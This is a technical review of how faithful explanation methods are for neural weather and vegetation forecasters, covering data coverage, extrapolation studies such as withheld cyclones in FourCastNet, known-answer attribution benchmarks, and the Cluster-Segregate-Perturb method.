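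Coverage is better than it looks, because many of the empty combinations can't occur. Minimum, mean and maximum temperatures rise and fall together, so no place has the minimum temperatures of a hot summer and the maximum temperatures of a cold spring in the same 150 days.

The size of this effect depends on how tightly the temperatures are linked. If the pattern of the mean determined the patterns of the minimum and maximum, only 567 combinations would be possible. The samples contain more than 567, so the link is looser. If each pattern of the mean could occur with three patterns of the minimum and three of the maximum, 5,103 combinations would be possible, and the samples would cover 15% of them. The 2.8% figure is therefore a lower limit on the share of possible weather that the dataset covers.

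For judging forecasts of real weather, it is more useful to know how often a new sample would fall in an empty combination. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical result, puts this chance at the number of combinations with exactly one sample, divided by the total number of samples. At most 783 of the 784 combinations can hold a single sample, so the chance is no more than 783/23,904, or 3.3%. About 97% of the combinations are empty, but ordinary weather would rarely land in one. (The estimate assumes independent samples. Nearby squares on the same dates have almost the same weather, so a new year could bring more surprises.)

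This reassurance doesn't apply to perturbed samples. An analyst who pairs the rainfall of one sample with the temperatures of another is no longer sampling natural weather, and most of the resulting combinations may have no examples in the training data.

The count doesn't show whether an empty combination is impossible or merely unobserved. It also depends on the number of weather patterns per variable. With two per variable, there would be only 32 combinations, and the samples would probably fill a much larger share of them. The count also leaves out the land, so common weather over an unusual kind of field counts as well-covered.

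### How long similar weather takes to return

Meteorologists met the same problem when they tried to forecast from analogues, past states of the atmosphere that closely resemble the present one. In 1969 Edward Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily maps of the Northern Hemisphere and found many mediocre analogues but no good ones. Van den Dool later estimated that finding two states of the hemisphere that match to within observational error would take about $10^{30}$ years of data, whereas the universe is about $10^{10}$ years old. *Contraction versus Recurrence* (2026) places this estimate within a general theory of recurrence.

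The number is so large because the waiting time grows exponentially with dimension. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, in *Probability Distributions for Analog-To-Target Distances*, derive the typical distance from a state to its $k$-th nearest analogue among $L$ independent past states. In suitable units it is

$$r_k \approx \left(\frac{k}{L}\right)^{1/d},$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the set of states that the system actually visits. Halving the distance to the nearest analogue takes $2^d$ times as much data, which is 8 times for $d = 3$ and about a billion times for $d = 30$. Likewise, raising $d$ from 3.1 to 6.6 multiplies the record needed for a match within 1% by ten million. An example in *Forecasting in the light of Big Data* (2017) has the same ratio, with about 100 time steps for the lower dimension and at least a billion for the higher one.

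Van den Dool's estimate applies to half the globe. Good analogues are much easier to find over a small area, or if one compares only two or three summary quantities. An EarthNet2021 scene is small, but a good analogue would have to match it for 150 days.

Rare states also take far longer to return than common ones. The average waiting time is one divided by the state's probability (Kac's lemma), so weather with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each time step returns after 10,000 steps on average.

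AI weather models typically learn from about 40 years of global data. That record is too short to contain a near-copy of today's global weather, yet the models still work. So if unfamiliar inputs give unreliable outputs, "unfamiliar" must mean more than lacking a near-copy in the training data.

### The convex-hull debate

One way to define the region that the training data cover is as their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training samples. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. By a common definition, a model interpolates inside the hull and extrapolates outside it. Using this definition, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that interpolation almost never happens in more than 100 dimensions.

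A point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training sample in at least one direction. High-dimensional space has so many directions that this is true of nearly every new point. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, interpolation becomes likely only with about $2^{d/2}/d$ samples. For the 150 numbers that summarise the weather in an EarthNet2021 sample, that is about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ samples. Weather doesn't fill a ball evenly, so the true requirement will differ, but strong links among the values don't necessarily reduce it. In one of their experiments, the data lay along a single curve that bent through all the dimensions, and the number of samples needed still grew exponentially.

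New samples also tend to fall outside the hull in a network's latent space. Balestriero and colleagues tested random selections of the 512 numbers in a trained image classifier's internal vectors. With 10 numbers, 90% of the ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but the share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Earlier the same year, Yousefzadeh (2021) reported in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* that every test image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, lay outside the hull, even in an internal layer of 64 numbers.

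Such classifiers usually label test images correctly, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull does not indicate how well a network will handle new data, a more modest claim than their title suggests. A point inside the hull can also be unlike the training data. For example, the average of all the rainfall series in a dataset lies well inside the hull, but it is a steady drizzle that may never occur anywhere.

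Yousefzadeh's measurements suggest that it is more useful to ask how far outside the hull an input lies than whether it lies outside. The most distant CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, while two training images were 4,838 units apart on average and the hull was 13,621 units across. He distinguishes this moderate extrapolation from leaving the scope of the training data, as when a classifier trained on photographs of shoes receives a scan of a liver. He does not draw an exact line between the two, partly because distances based on pixel values aren't always meaningful. For example, moving a cat across a picture changes many pixels without changing what the picture shows.

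### Distances between internal vectors

The sparseness that Verma and Saha see in the latent space could mean that few training samples have internal vectors near the new input's, or that training did little to determine the network's output there. An explanation may be unreliable when the output is poorly determined, but researchers can directly measure only the lack of nearby training samples.

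The simplest measure is the distance from the altered input's internal vector $z$ to the $k$-th nearest training vector. We can compare it with the same distance for real samples that the network did not train on. If the altered input's distance is larger than that of 99% of these samples, its internal vector is unusual compared with those of real data.

The Mahalanobis distance instead compares $z$ with the whole cloud of training vectors:

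$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is their mean and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how the components vary together. Take two components with a correlation of 0.8, measured in standard deviations. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in the ordinary sense. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3, because the first point follows the usual pattern and the second breaks it. The measure can thus detect ordinary values in a strange combination.

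This distance does poorly when the training vectors form several separate clusters. If spring and late-summer scenes form two clusters, a point halfway between them can have a distance near zero although no training sample is nearby. Nearest-neighbour distance would be large there. But it is also large in other sparsely sampled regions, including regions of rare weather that the network handles well, and, like LIME's distance weights, it becomes less informative as the dimension grows. By Platzer and colleagues' formula, the 40th nearest neighbour is 3.4 times as far away as the nearest one for $d = 3$, but only 2.5% farther for $d = 150$.

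Size is a more practical obstacle. A ConvLSTM layer with 524,288 numbers per time step would have a covariance matrix with more than 100 billion distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 23,904 samples. Averaging each of the layer's 32 maps to one number makes the calculation easy, but the averages can't distinguish a storm in the wrong place from one in the right place.

A small distance may also be misleading because the network has discarded whatever made the input strange. If the network ignores pressure, an impossible pressure changes neither the internal vector nor the output. This doesn't affect a description of the network, but it matters to anyone who takes the small distance as a sign that the forecast is right.

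*When to Trust Memory* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting system for rivers, traffic and energy that retrieves the most similar past samples and checks both how similar they are and how much their outcomes varied. The second check matters because similar samples are of little use if half of them led to a flood and half did not. An analyst could apply both checks to a perturbed input, though neither shows what the true outcome would have been.

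### Cyclones withheld from training

A more direct test is to remove known events from the training data and then run the network on them, because the true outcome is available. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model, in a 2025 study.

They trained it on five versions of the weather record from 1979 to 2015. The first was complete. For the second, they removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This cut a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. The third was a control, for which they removed the same number of samples at random but kept the strong cyclones. The fourth excluded strong cyclones only in the western Pacific, and the fifth only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each version, 25 in all.

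Sun and colleagues tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressure fell below 970 hPa. The networks trained on the complete record and the control networks forecast the storms' development fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely went below 980 hPa. When the forecasts started from cyclones already stronger than any in the reduced record, these networks predicted that the storms would weaken.

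The control rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. The reduced record also still contained low pressures, in many deep storms outside the tropics, but pressure and wind are related differently in those storms. Familiar pressure values therefore did not help when the combination of pressure and wind was new.

The results were better when the training data lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean. All the forecasts showed the unfamiliar storms intensifying, and many reached pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, the network trained without strong cyclones from that region did about as well as the one trained on the complete record.

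An analyst might explain the network trained without strong cyclones by varying a storm's starting pressure and plotting its forecasts. Each altered map could be realistic, since real cyclones reach these pressures. The plot would correctly show that the network predicts weakening for very deep cyclones, but it would mislead the analyst about how real ones behave. Ordinary test scores would not reveal the problem, because this network was as accurate as the others for global weather and for weaker cyclones.

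### Learning from storms elsewhere

In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai. The highest value for that area in the training data of three AI weather models was 33 mm, yet two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) considered two explanations in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. The models might have extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai, or they might have learned from heavier rain in similar storms elsewhere, which they call translocation.

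Researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data in which similar storms outside the Dubai area never brought more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours, leaving the Dubai data unchanged. The model's new rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm, although the model still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly.

This is good evidence that GraphCast uses what it learned from distant storms, but weaker evidence that it can't extrapolate. The altered data still contain those storms, but with false rainfall totals, so the model learns that such storms never bring more than 30 mm. The cyclone experiment avoids this problem because it removed the storms altogether.

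Whether an input is unfamiliar therefore depends on what one compares it with. The Dubai rainfall was unprecedented for Dubai but not for the Northern Hemisphere. Sun and colleagues speculate that similar storms from different places may have neighbouring vectors in the latent space. The network would then be interpolating between storms in its training data, even when the storm is new to its location. If the vegetation forecaster works this way, it may have no difficulty with a wet, cool spring that is new to one region, provided that other regions had similar springs.

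However, a model can still fail when its training data include similar events. The five heaviest rainfalls from comparable storms between 2020 and 2023 brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, and GraphCast's training data included events of up to 126 mm. Its five-day forecasts for these storms reached only 30 to 60 mm. Rarity could explain part of this, but so could the tendency of AI weather models to smooth out small features. FuXi, the third model in the Dubai study, predicted about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, although the storm was equally unfamiliar in both cases.

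### Record-breaking weather and the choice of test

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* reports that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all underestimated how often the weather broke local records and by how much. Their errors were larger when the weather broke a record by a wider margin. The paper presents this as evidence that such models can't extrapolate.

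Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even a perfect forecast of the average would seem too low if we checked it only on the hottest days. Suppose the forecast is 38 °C and the day's maximum temperature has a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. Among such days, those hotter than 40 °C average about 41 °C, so the forecast seems 3 °C too low. For days hotter than 42 °C, it seems 4.7 °C too low. This apparent error comes from selecting days by their outcome, not from a failure to extrapolate.

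Sun and colleagues also chose their storms by outcome, but selection can't explain their cyclone results in the same way, because they tested every network on the same storms and only some of the networks failed.

Van Velthoven and colleagues instead used weather from 2022 to compare four AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts with the leading physics-based ensemble. They scored all cases, whether or not a record fell. The AI models did better on heat and cold records at almost every forecast length and margin beyond the old record. For wind, their advantage shrank as the margin grew. These were local records, so the models could have learned from stronger events elsewhere, and the results are compatible with the failure on cyclones that were missing from the training data worldwide.

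Models can also perform well on rare events that remain in the training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models had a larger relative advantage over the physics-based ensemble near cyclones than across the globe. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that also trained on a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts were on average as accurate as forecasts leading operational models made at least a day later.

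Withholding data would also show how much sparse coverage affects explanations of the vegetation forecaster. One could remove all the hot, wet summers from EarthNet2021, retrain the network several times, and measure how its forecasts for such summers respond to added rain. For comparison, one could retrain a second set of networks after removing the same number of samples at random. Each of the 25 FourCastNet networks took about seven days on four high-end processors, but retraining the small ConvLSTM should need much less computation. If both sets responded alike, the network could evidently learn the effect of rain in hot summers from other weather. If they differed, an analyst would have reason to distrust explanations that rely on combinations the dataset lacks.

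## Tests of explanations against known answers

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a network trained on real weather, so nobody can prove that a given explanation is wrong. Looking sensible is only weak evidence that an explanation is correct. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) points out that people are satisfied when a method highlights a cat's ears, but this doesn't prove that the network used the ears. Deletion tests can show that one method ranks regions better than another, but even the better method may miss the regions that matter most.

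Mamalakis and colleagues created a problem in which they knew how much each input contributed to the output. They trained a network on it and compared explanations of the network's predictions with those known contributions.

### A target with known contributions

The inputs are a million artificial maps of monthly sea surface temperature. Each map covers 458 ocean cells on a 10° grid and shows how far each cell departs from its usual temperature for that month. Mamalakis and colleagues drew the maps from a normal distribution with the same correlations as real observations, so neighbouring cells have similar values and some distant ones vary together.

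For each map they computed a target, which stands for something like the climate of one region:

$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{458} C_i(x_i).$$

Each function $C_i$ depends only on cell $i$. It is piecewise linear with five break points, equals zero when the cell is at its usual temperature, and resembles the functions of neighbouring cells. The true attribution of cell $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$. If a map had three cells contributing 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, the target would be 0.4 and those three numbers would be the correct explanation.

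Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 maps. On the remaining maps, it explained slightly more than 99% of the target's variance, while a linear regression explained 65%. They then scored each explanation by how well its attributions correlated with the true attributions across the map.

Occlusion, which here sets one cell at a time to zero, had an average correlation with the truth of about 0.8, matching the best gradient-based methods. The test's design favours occlusion, because setting cell $i$ to zero changes $F$ by exactly $C_i(x_i)$. If Mamalakis and colleagues had applied occlusion to $F$ itself, it would have scored 1, so the shortfall comes from differences between the network and $F$.

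The known answer also depends on a choice of baseline. $C_i(x_i)$ is the cell's contribution relative to a value of zero. Relative to a value of 1, the contribution would be $C_i(x_i) - C_i(1)$. Explanations can also depend heavily on what zero represents in the input. For a second benchmark, in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a convolutional network to tell whether circles or squares covered more of an image. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network to keep its predictions the same. Several methods now assigned zero relevance to the shapes themselves, because the shapes' pixels had become zero.

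### Accurate networks with different attributions

A network can predict the target almost perfectly and still weight the inputs differently than the target does. Suppose the target is $x_1 + x_2$, where both cells have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95. A network that computes $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ has an error of $0.5(x_1 - x_2)$, which is small because the cells are so highly correlated. The network explains 99.4% of the target's variance, yet it weights the first cell three times as heavily as the second.

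On a map where both cells equal 1, the benchmark's correct attributions are 1 and 1, while the network's are 1.5 and 0.5. A method that described this network perfectly would therefore get less than a full score. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) point out more generally, in *Finding the right XAI method*, that such known answers are only approximations for a trained network. An exact answer would require perfect knowledge of how the network uses its inputs, or a specially engineered model.

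In 2025 Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, used the same kind of benchmark to study what happens as correlation grows. They considered two possible effects. Correlation might make explanations less faithful to the network, or it might let networks learn different functions that predict equally well. (Statisticians call a set of such models a Rashomon set.)

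Their maps had 460 ocean cells. They made nine datasets with increasing correlation, starting from the observed correlation matrix and repeatedly mixing in a matrix of ones:

$$\Sigma_i = (1-w_i)\,\Sigma_{i-1} + w_i\,\Sigma_{\text{ones}}, \qquad w_i = 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 0.9.$$

By this formula, two cells with no correlation in the observations have a correlation of 0.1 in the first dataset, 0.94 in the sixth and 0.9996 in the ninth. The maps in the ninth dataset are nearly uniform, much like rainfall within an EarthNet2021 scene. For each dataset, Krell and colleagues trained ten networks with each of four sample sizes (1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million maps), for 360 networks in all. Each set of ten differed only in their random starting weights.

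### LIME and KernelSHAP on 460 cells

Krell and colleagues tried LIME on this benchmark, found "practically zero agreement" between its explanations and the known answer, and dropped LIME from their analysis. They mention LIME's instability and doubts about its assumption that models are locally linear.

The second reason fits this benchmark poorly. If LIME replaces cells with zero, the target for a masked map is

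$$F(\tilde{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{460} z_i\, C_i(x_i),$$

which is exactly linear in the mask. LIME's coefficients for $F$ would therefore equal the true attributions, even though nearly all its copies lack about half of the map. LIME's failure to sample near the original input does no harm when every cell contributes independently of the others.

Something else must have gone wrong. LIME may have had too few model runs to estimate 460 coefficients, or its settings may have limited how many cells could have nonzero coefficients. The networks may also have responded to masked maps differently from $F$. The result is a reason for caution about using LIME on such maps, but it doesn't identify the cause, because Krell and colleagues don't describe their LIME settings.

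KernelSHAP did much better. Like LIME, it fits a linear regression to predictions on masked copies of a map, but it weights the copies so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. Repeated explanations of the same map differed with 1,000 or 5,000 model runs but were stable with 10,000. At 10,000 runs, they also agreed with the known answer about as well as a gradient-based method did. This suggests that the networks' predictions on masked maps contained plenty of usable information.

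KernelSHAP needed ten thousand runs for 460 cells, whereas 461 suitable masks would determine all the attributions exactly for $F$ itself. It presumably needed more because it draws masks at random and the networks are only approximately additive. If the number of runs grew in proportion to the number of inputs, explaining each of the 2,457,600 weather values in an EarthNet2021 sample would take more than 50 million forecasts.

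### What stronger correlation changed

In the networks trained on 1,000 maps, the explanations' average agreement with the known answer rose at first as correlation increased, and did not fall below its starting level. One might expect a steady decline, but Krell and colleagues suspect that the more uniform maps made the problem easier to learn.

However, the spread in agreement widened, with a jump at the sixth dataset. Some explanations matched the known answer more closely than before, while others matched it worse than any had under weak correlation. For the same map, explanations also varied more from one network to another. With a million training maps, agreement was high and the spread was narrow, even under the strongest correlation.

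Few real datasets are so large. EarthNet2021 has far fewer samples, and its inputs are far bigger than these maps.

When the ten networks' explanations of a map agreed with one another, they also tended to agree with the known answer, and the relationship was roughly linear. Agreement between networks can therefore serve as a check when the answer isn't known, which supports the earlier suggestion to retrain a network a few times and compare the results. Krell and colleagues caution that the relationship may not hold for other data or architectures.

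### Faithfulness scores and their circularity

Krell and colleagues attribute the wider spread mainly to networks that performed equally well but learned different functions, rather than to less faithful explanations. Their evidence includes two faithfulness scores, which compare an explanation with the network instead of with $F$.

To calculate the first score, they set 50 randomly chosen cells to zero, recorded the change in the prediction, and repeated this 30 times. The score is the correlation between these changes and the summed attributions of the replaced cells. For the second score, they replaced one cell at a time with each of five fixed values: the mean, and half or one standard deviation above or below it. They correlated the average change in the prediction for each cell with the size of that cell's attribution. As correlation increased, both scores improved slightly at first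 and then showed no clear decline.

But these tests perturb the input in the same way as the methods they are supposed to check. In the ninth dataset, if one cell is at 1, a neighbouring cell should be within a few hundredths of 1. Setting that neighbour to zero puts it at least 37 conditional standard deviations from its expected value. A high score therefore means the explanation predicts how the network responds to impossible maps, but it may still be wrong about possible ones.

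Such circularity could favour perturbation methods, particularly those that use the same replacement value as the test. There is no sign of that here, since KernelSHAP scored lower than input × gradient, which multiplies each cell's value by the slope of the prediction and replaces nothing. However, the scores can't detect an error that the replacement causes in both the explanation and the test.

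The networks trained on a million maps are better evidence for Krell and colleagues' view. KernelSHAP recovered the known answer almost perfectly for these networks, even though it fed them the same kind of unrealistic maps. Strong correlation therefore doesn't necessarily ruin a perturbation-based explanation. It did little harm here because the networks had learned a function in which each cell's contribution doesn't depend on its neighbours' values. A storm or vegetation model may not learn such a simple function.

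### Explaining blocks of cells

Krell and colleagues also divided the maps into square blocks, from 2 × 2 to 8 × 8 cells, and ran KernelSHAP on four of the ten networks for each dataset. Agreement with the known answer was substantially higher for 2 × 2 blocks than for single cells, and the increase was often largest for the strongly correlated datasets.

In the two-cell example, the network gave the cells 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 1, but the total is 2 either way. If networks differ mainly in how they divide credit among neighbours, adding up the neighbours' values removes most of the difference. It also loses spatial detail, since a 2 × 2 block on this grid covers 20° of latitude, or about 2,200 km.

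For each block, Krell and colleagues compared the attribution from masking the whole block with the sum of its cells' separate attributions. The two agreed with the known answer to nearly the same degree. The researchers argue that the results would differ if correlation were making KernelSHAP inaccurate. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because in any additive model the block's attribution equals the sum by definition, whatever the correlation. The match mostly confirms that these networks are close to additive.

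### Coastal fog and the choice of groups

In an earlier study of a real forecasting model, changing how the inputs were grouped reversed the explanation. In *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, Krell, Kamangir and colleagues examined FogNet, a three-dimensional convolutional network that predicts a day ahead whether visibility at an airport on the Texas coast will fall below 6,400 m. Its input has 384 maps of 32 × 32 cells, or 393,216 numbers, which the researchers sort into five physical groups, such as wind or the temperature and humidity at different heights.

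Permutation importance was measured for patches within a map, for whole maps, and for five groups of maps. To compare these levels, the patch and map scores were added up within each group. The group that includes vertical air motion and surface moisture ranked as the most important when patches or single maps were shuffled, but as the least important when whole groups were shuffled. The temperature and humidity group had almost no importance at the patch level but a good deal when shuffled as a whole.

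Both results can be correct. Suppose a model uses the average of ten nearly identical maps, each with variance $\sigma^2$. Shuffling all ten together raises the mean squared error by $2\sigma^2$. Shuffling one changes the average a tenth as much, so the error rises by $2\sigma^2/100$, and the ten separate scores add up to $2\sigma^2/10$. Shuffling the maps separately therefore cuts the group's apparent importance by nine-tenths. A group with one informative map keeps its full score, so the ranking of the two groups can easily reverse.

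The physics of fog is a reason to expect this. Fog often forms when temperature increases with height near the ground, and data from a single level can't show that increase. Krell and colleagues conclude that FogNet learned such large-scale patterns, and they recommend comparing several groupings because each can be used to answer a different question.

That advice is reasonable, but the researchers' interpretation can't be checked because FogNet has no known answer. Shuffling one level but not the next also creates unrealistic profiles, which could affect the scores for reasons unrelated to the scale of the patterns. The patch scores were also unstable. The researchers ran three repetitions of 80 hours each, and the resulting maps had little similarity, although the ranking of the 384 inputs was fairly consistent.

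Retraining the network without one group of inputs at a time avoids unrealistic inputs. It made the five groups look about equally important, presumably because a retrained network can use the remaining inputs in place of the missing ones. This again shows that different networks can reach similar skill using different inputs. The method is impractical for individual input values, since retraining FogNet once for each would take about 90 years of computing.

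### LIME on sound and other time series

*Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2024) compares nine explanation methods on eight time series datasets, using a ResNet and an InceptionTime model trained on each. Its faithfulness test sets every input with a non-negligible attribution to zero and checks whether the predicted class changes. The table shows the percentage of samples whose predicted class changed, with the ResNet first.

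| Data | LIME | KernelSHAP | Occlusion | LIME on differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 0 / 0 | 87 / 78 | 94 / 92 | 45 / 62 |
| Engine noise (FordA) | 6 / 7 | 51 / 43 | 57 / 47 | 49 / 42 |
| Hand movements (GunPoint) | 12 / 48 | 58 / 48 | 74 / 72 | 4 / 60 |
| Heartbeats (ECGFiveDays) | 26 / 39 | 39 / 57 | 61 / 100 | 35 / 96 |
| Heartbeats (ECG5000) | 1 / 9 | 3 / 75 | 95 / 99 | 74 / 40 |
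| Kitchen appliances | 3 / 11 | 58 / 73 | 82 / 94 | 49 / 26 |
| Electric devices | 70 / 59 | 100 / 89 | 100 / 72 | 79 / 79 |
| Earthquakes | 2 / 4 | 50 / 17 | 77 / 45 | 86 / 15 |

Removing the inputs that LIME identified never changed the predicted digit in the audio recordings, whereas removing those that occlusion identified changed it more than 90% of the time. All the methods ran with default settings where possible, and Rezaei and Liu note that tuning could improve some of them.

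The test also puts LIME at a disadvantage. LIME usually selected only a few inputs, so the test removed only a few of the thousands of values in a recording, and a network can easily recognise a digit without them. If a method gave every value a noticeable positive score, the test would erase the whole recording and the method would probably do well. The low scores show that the inputs LIME selected are not enough to account for the prediction, but they don't show that LIME selected the wrong inputs.

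The last column gives the scores for LIME when it perturbs the changes between successive values instead of the values themselves. Rezaei and Liu add a step before the network that converts the changes back into the original series. Setting one change to zero shifts all the later values, so a few selected inputs can alter much more of the series, which may explain some of the higher scores. The scores in the two LIME columns therefore come from very different alterations.

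A later study connects LIME's poor results to its short explanations. Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, explained networks both by time step and by frequency. A brief pulse contains many frequencies, and a pure tone continues through the whole series, so no single pattern can occupy only a few time steps and a few frequencies. In a series of $N$ steps, the two counts satisfy

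$$N_t \, N_f \ge N.$$

If two explanations violate a version of this bound that ignores tiny values, they must describe different patterns. That can be correct, since a network may use both a pulse and a rhythm. But LIME's explanations violated the bound for at least 64% of the samples with every network and dataset, including artificial samples that contained only one of the two planted patterns.

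Rezaei and colleagues trace this to LIME's limit on how many inputs its linear model can use. If LIME keeps ten time steps and ten frequencies in a series of 500 steps, the product is 100, and the bound fails regardless of what the network does. In their example, combining 100 LIME runs with different random seeds revealed a complete wave where a single run had marked only scattered points. Combining runs takes 100 times as many model evaluations and doesn't make the perturbed series more realistic.

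### Evidence in LIME's favour

Krell and colleagues consider LIME-based methods worth further research because Flora and colleagues (2022) obtained attributions comparable to SHAP's with a variant called Faster-LIME. Agreement with SHAP doesn't show that the attributions are correct, since both methods rely on perturbed inputs. Still, the result suggests that LIME's near-zero score on the sea-temperature maps may not carry over to other versions of LIME or other settings.

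LIME also passed Rezaei and Liu's test for most electric-device samples and did well in the video study described earlier, which scored whole regions instead of separate values.

### Gaps in the benchmarks

The sea-temperature benchmark has a clear answer because its cells don't interact. If the target were $x_1 x_2$, with both cells at 2, setting either one to zero would reduce the target from 4 to zero. The cells can't both get full credit, and splitting it equally, as Shapley values do, is a convention. Storm and vegetation models depend on such interactions, which are also where LIME's distant samples cause the most trouble, but the benchmark leaves them out.

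The benchmark with circles and squares requires a network to recognise shapes, but Mamalakis and colleagues did not test any version of LIME on it. Bommer and colleagues' evaluation on climate maps likewise focuses mainly on methods that use the network's internal workings.

The largest gap in these studies is their treatment of time. The sea-temperature networks receive a single map, and Mamalakis and colleagues left recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, to future work. Rezaei and colleagues included forecasts of temperature, traffic and electricity demand, but these networks predict a single value and nobody knows their true attributions. None of the studies tests a network like the ConvLSTM, which takes its own output as its next input. A known-answer test for such a network could use a simulated field in which rain at one step has a fixed effect several steps later.

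Partial dependence is also missing from these tests. Apley compared partial-dependence curves with a known answer, but with only two inputs. The sea-temperature benchmark would allow the same comparison with 460 inputs, because the correct curve for cell $i$ is $C_i$ plus a constant. Krell and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone could compute the curves for networks trained at each level of correlation and see at what level they begin to differ from the correct ones.

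## Perturbing real samples within groups of similar weather

Verma and Saha designed their method, Cluster-Segregate-Perturb (CSP), to answer their own three-part argument. It alters real training samples rather than generating weather from scratch. It changes one variable at a time by amounts meant to stay within natural limits, so the network should still give reasonable predictions. It then averages the results within groups of samples with similar weather. This puts CSP between LIME and partial dependence.

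CSP avoids the sharp edges and sudden jumps that masks create. However, several of its changes produce weather that no place in Europe has ever had, and the grouping does nothing to prevent this.

### Sorting samples by weather

CSP first reduces each weather variable to a series of 30 scene averages. For each variable, k-means clustering then sorts the series from all samples into $K$ clusters. It assigns each series to the nearest of $K$ typical series, called centroids, then recalculates the centroids, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing.

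"Nearest" here refers to soft dynamic time warping. Ordinary dynamic time warping stretches or compresses parts of two series in time until they match as well as possible, then adds up the squared differences that remain. The soft version replaces the single best alignment with a smooth minimum over all alignments $\pi$:

$$D_\gamma(u, v) = -\gamma \log \sum_{\pi} \exp\!\left( -\frac{1}{\gamma} \sum_{(s,t) \in \pi} (u_s - v_t)^2 \right),$$

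where $\gamma$ controls the smoothing.

The rainfall series (0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 0) contain the same rain two steps apart. Their step-by-step squared differences add up to 72. Ordinary time warping matches the two wet steps to each other and gives a distance of zero. This is useful for recognising similar patterns, but two steps are ten days in EarthNet2021, and the same rain may help plants more or less depending on whether it arrives before or after a hot spell. Samples in the same rainfall cluster can therefore differ in ways that affect vegetation.

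Verma and Saha tried every $K$ from 2 to 15 and chose the best using a score that rewards tight clusters and penalises pairs of similar centroids. They set the threshold for "similar" by trial and error. This procedure gave the seven or nine patterns per variable mentioned earlier. Three of the nine pressure clusters contained noise, which they disregarded.

A group, which they call a weather segment, consists of all samples with the same five cluster numbers, wherever in Europe they come from.

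### Shifting the weather in one group

Verma and Saha's example group has cluster numbers 6, 5, 5, 4 and 2 for rainfall, pressure, and mean, minimum and maximum temperature. It contains 465 samples, about 2% of the dataset.

The method adds a constant to one variable at a time, in every cell and at all 30 time steps of each sample. Temperature gets seven shifts from −10 to +20 °C, pressure seven from −30 to +30 hPa, and rainfall seven from −2 to +10 mm. The three temperature series shift by the same amount, so the minimum stays below the maximum. Each set of seven includes a shift of zero, so there are 19 distinct versions of each sample, which makes 8,835 forecasts for the group and 454,176 for the whole dataset.

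They then average the predicted NDVI over the samples in group $S$:

$$\bar{y}_S(\delta) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \mathrm{NDVI}(x + \delta),$$

where $\mathrm{NDVI}(x+\delta)$ is the network's forecast after a shift of $\delta$. For the 465 samples, this gives seven average NDVI series per variable, one for each shift.

To reduce these to a single sensitivity, they compare every shift $a$ with every other shift $b$ and divide the difference in NDVI by the difference in weather:

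$$\text{sensitivity}_S = \frac{1}{42} \sum_{a \neq b} \frac{\left|\bar{y}_S(a) - \bar{y}_S(b)\right|}{|a - b|}.$$

The published formula lacks the factor 1/42, and the formula for combining the groups multiplies each group's result by its size without dividing by the total. Used as written, the two formulas would give results about a million times larger than an average, so the reported values must be averages.

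Finally, they fit a curve to seven points per variable. Each point's horizontal position is the group's mean weather plus the shift, and its vertical position is the median of the average NDVI series. They tried exponential, logarithmic, sinusoidal and other curves, and parabolas fitted best in most groups.

### The published sensitivities

The sensitivities below are averages over all groups, weighted by size. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages and shifts.

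| Variable | Sensitivity | Standard deviation | Average after shifting | Sensitivity × range of shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 0.0183 per mm | 0.0043 | −0.5 to 11.5 mm | 0.22 |
| Temperature | 0.0034 per °C | 0.0014 | 10 to 40 °C | 0.10 |
| Pressure | 0.0015 per hPa | 0.0007 | 990 to 1,050 hPa | 0.09 |

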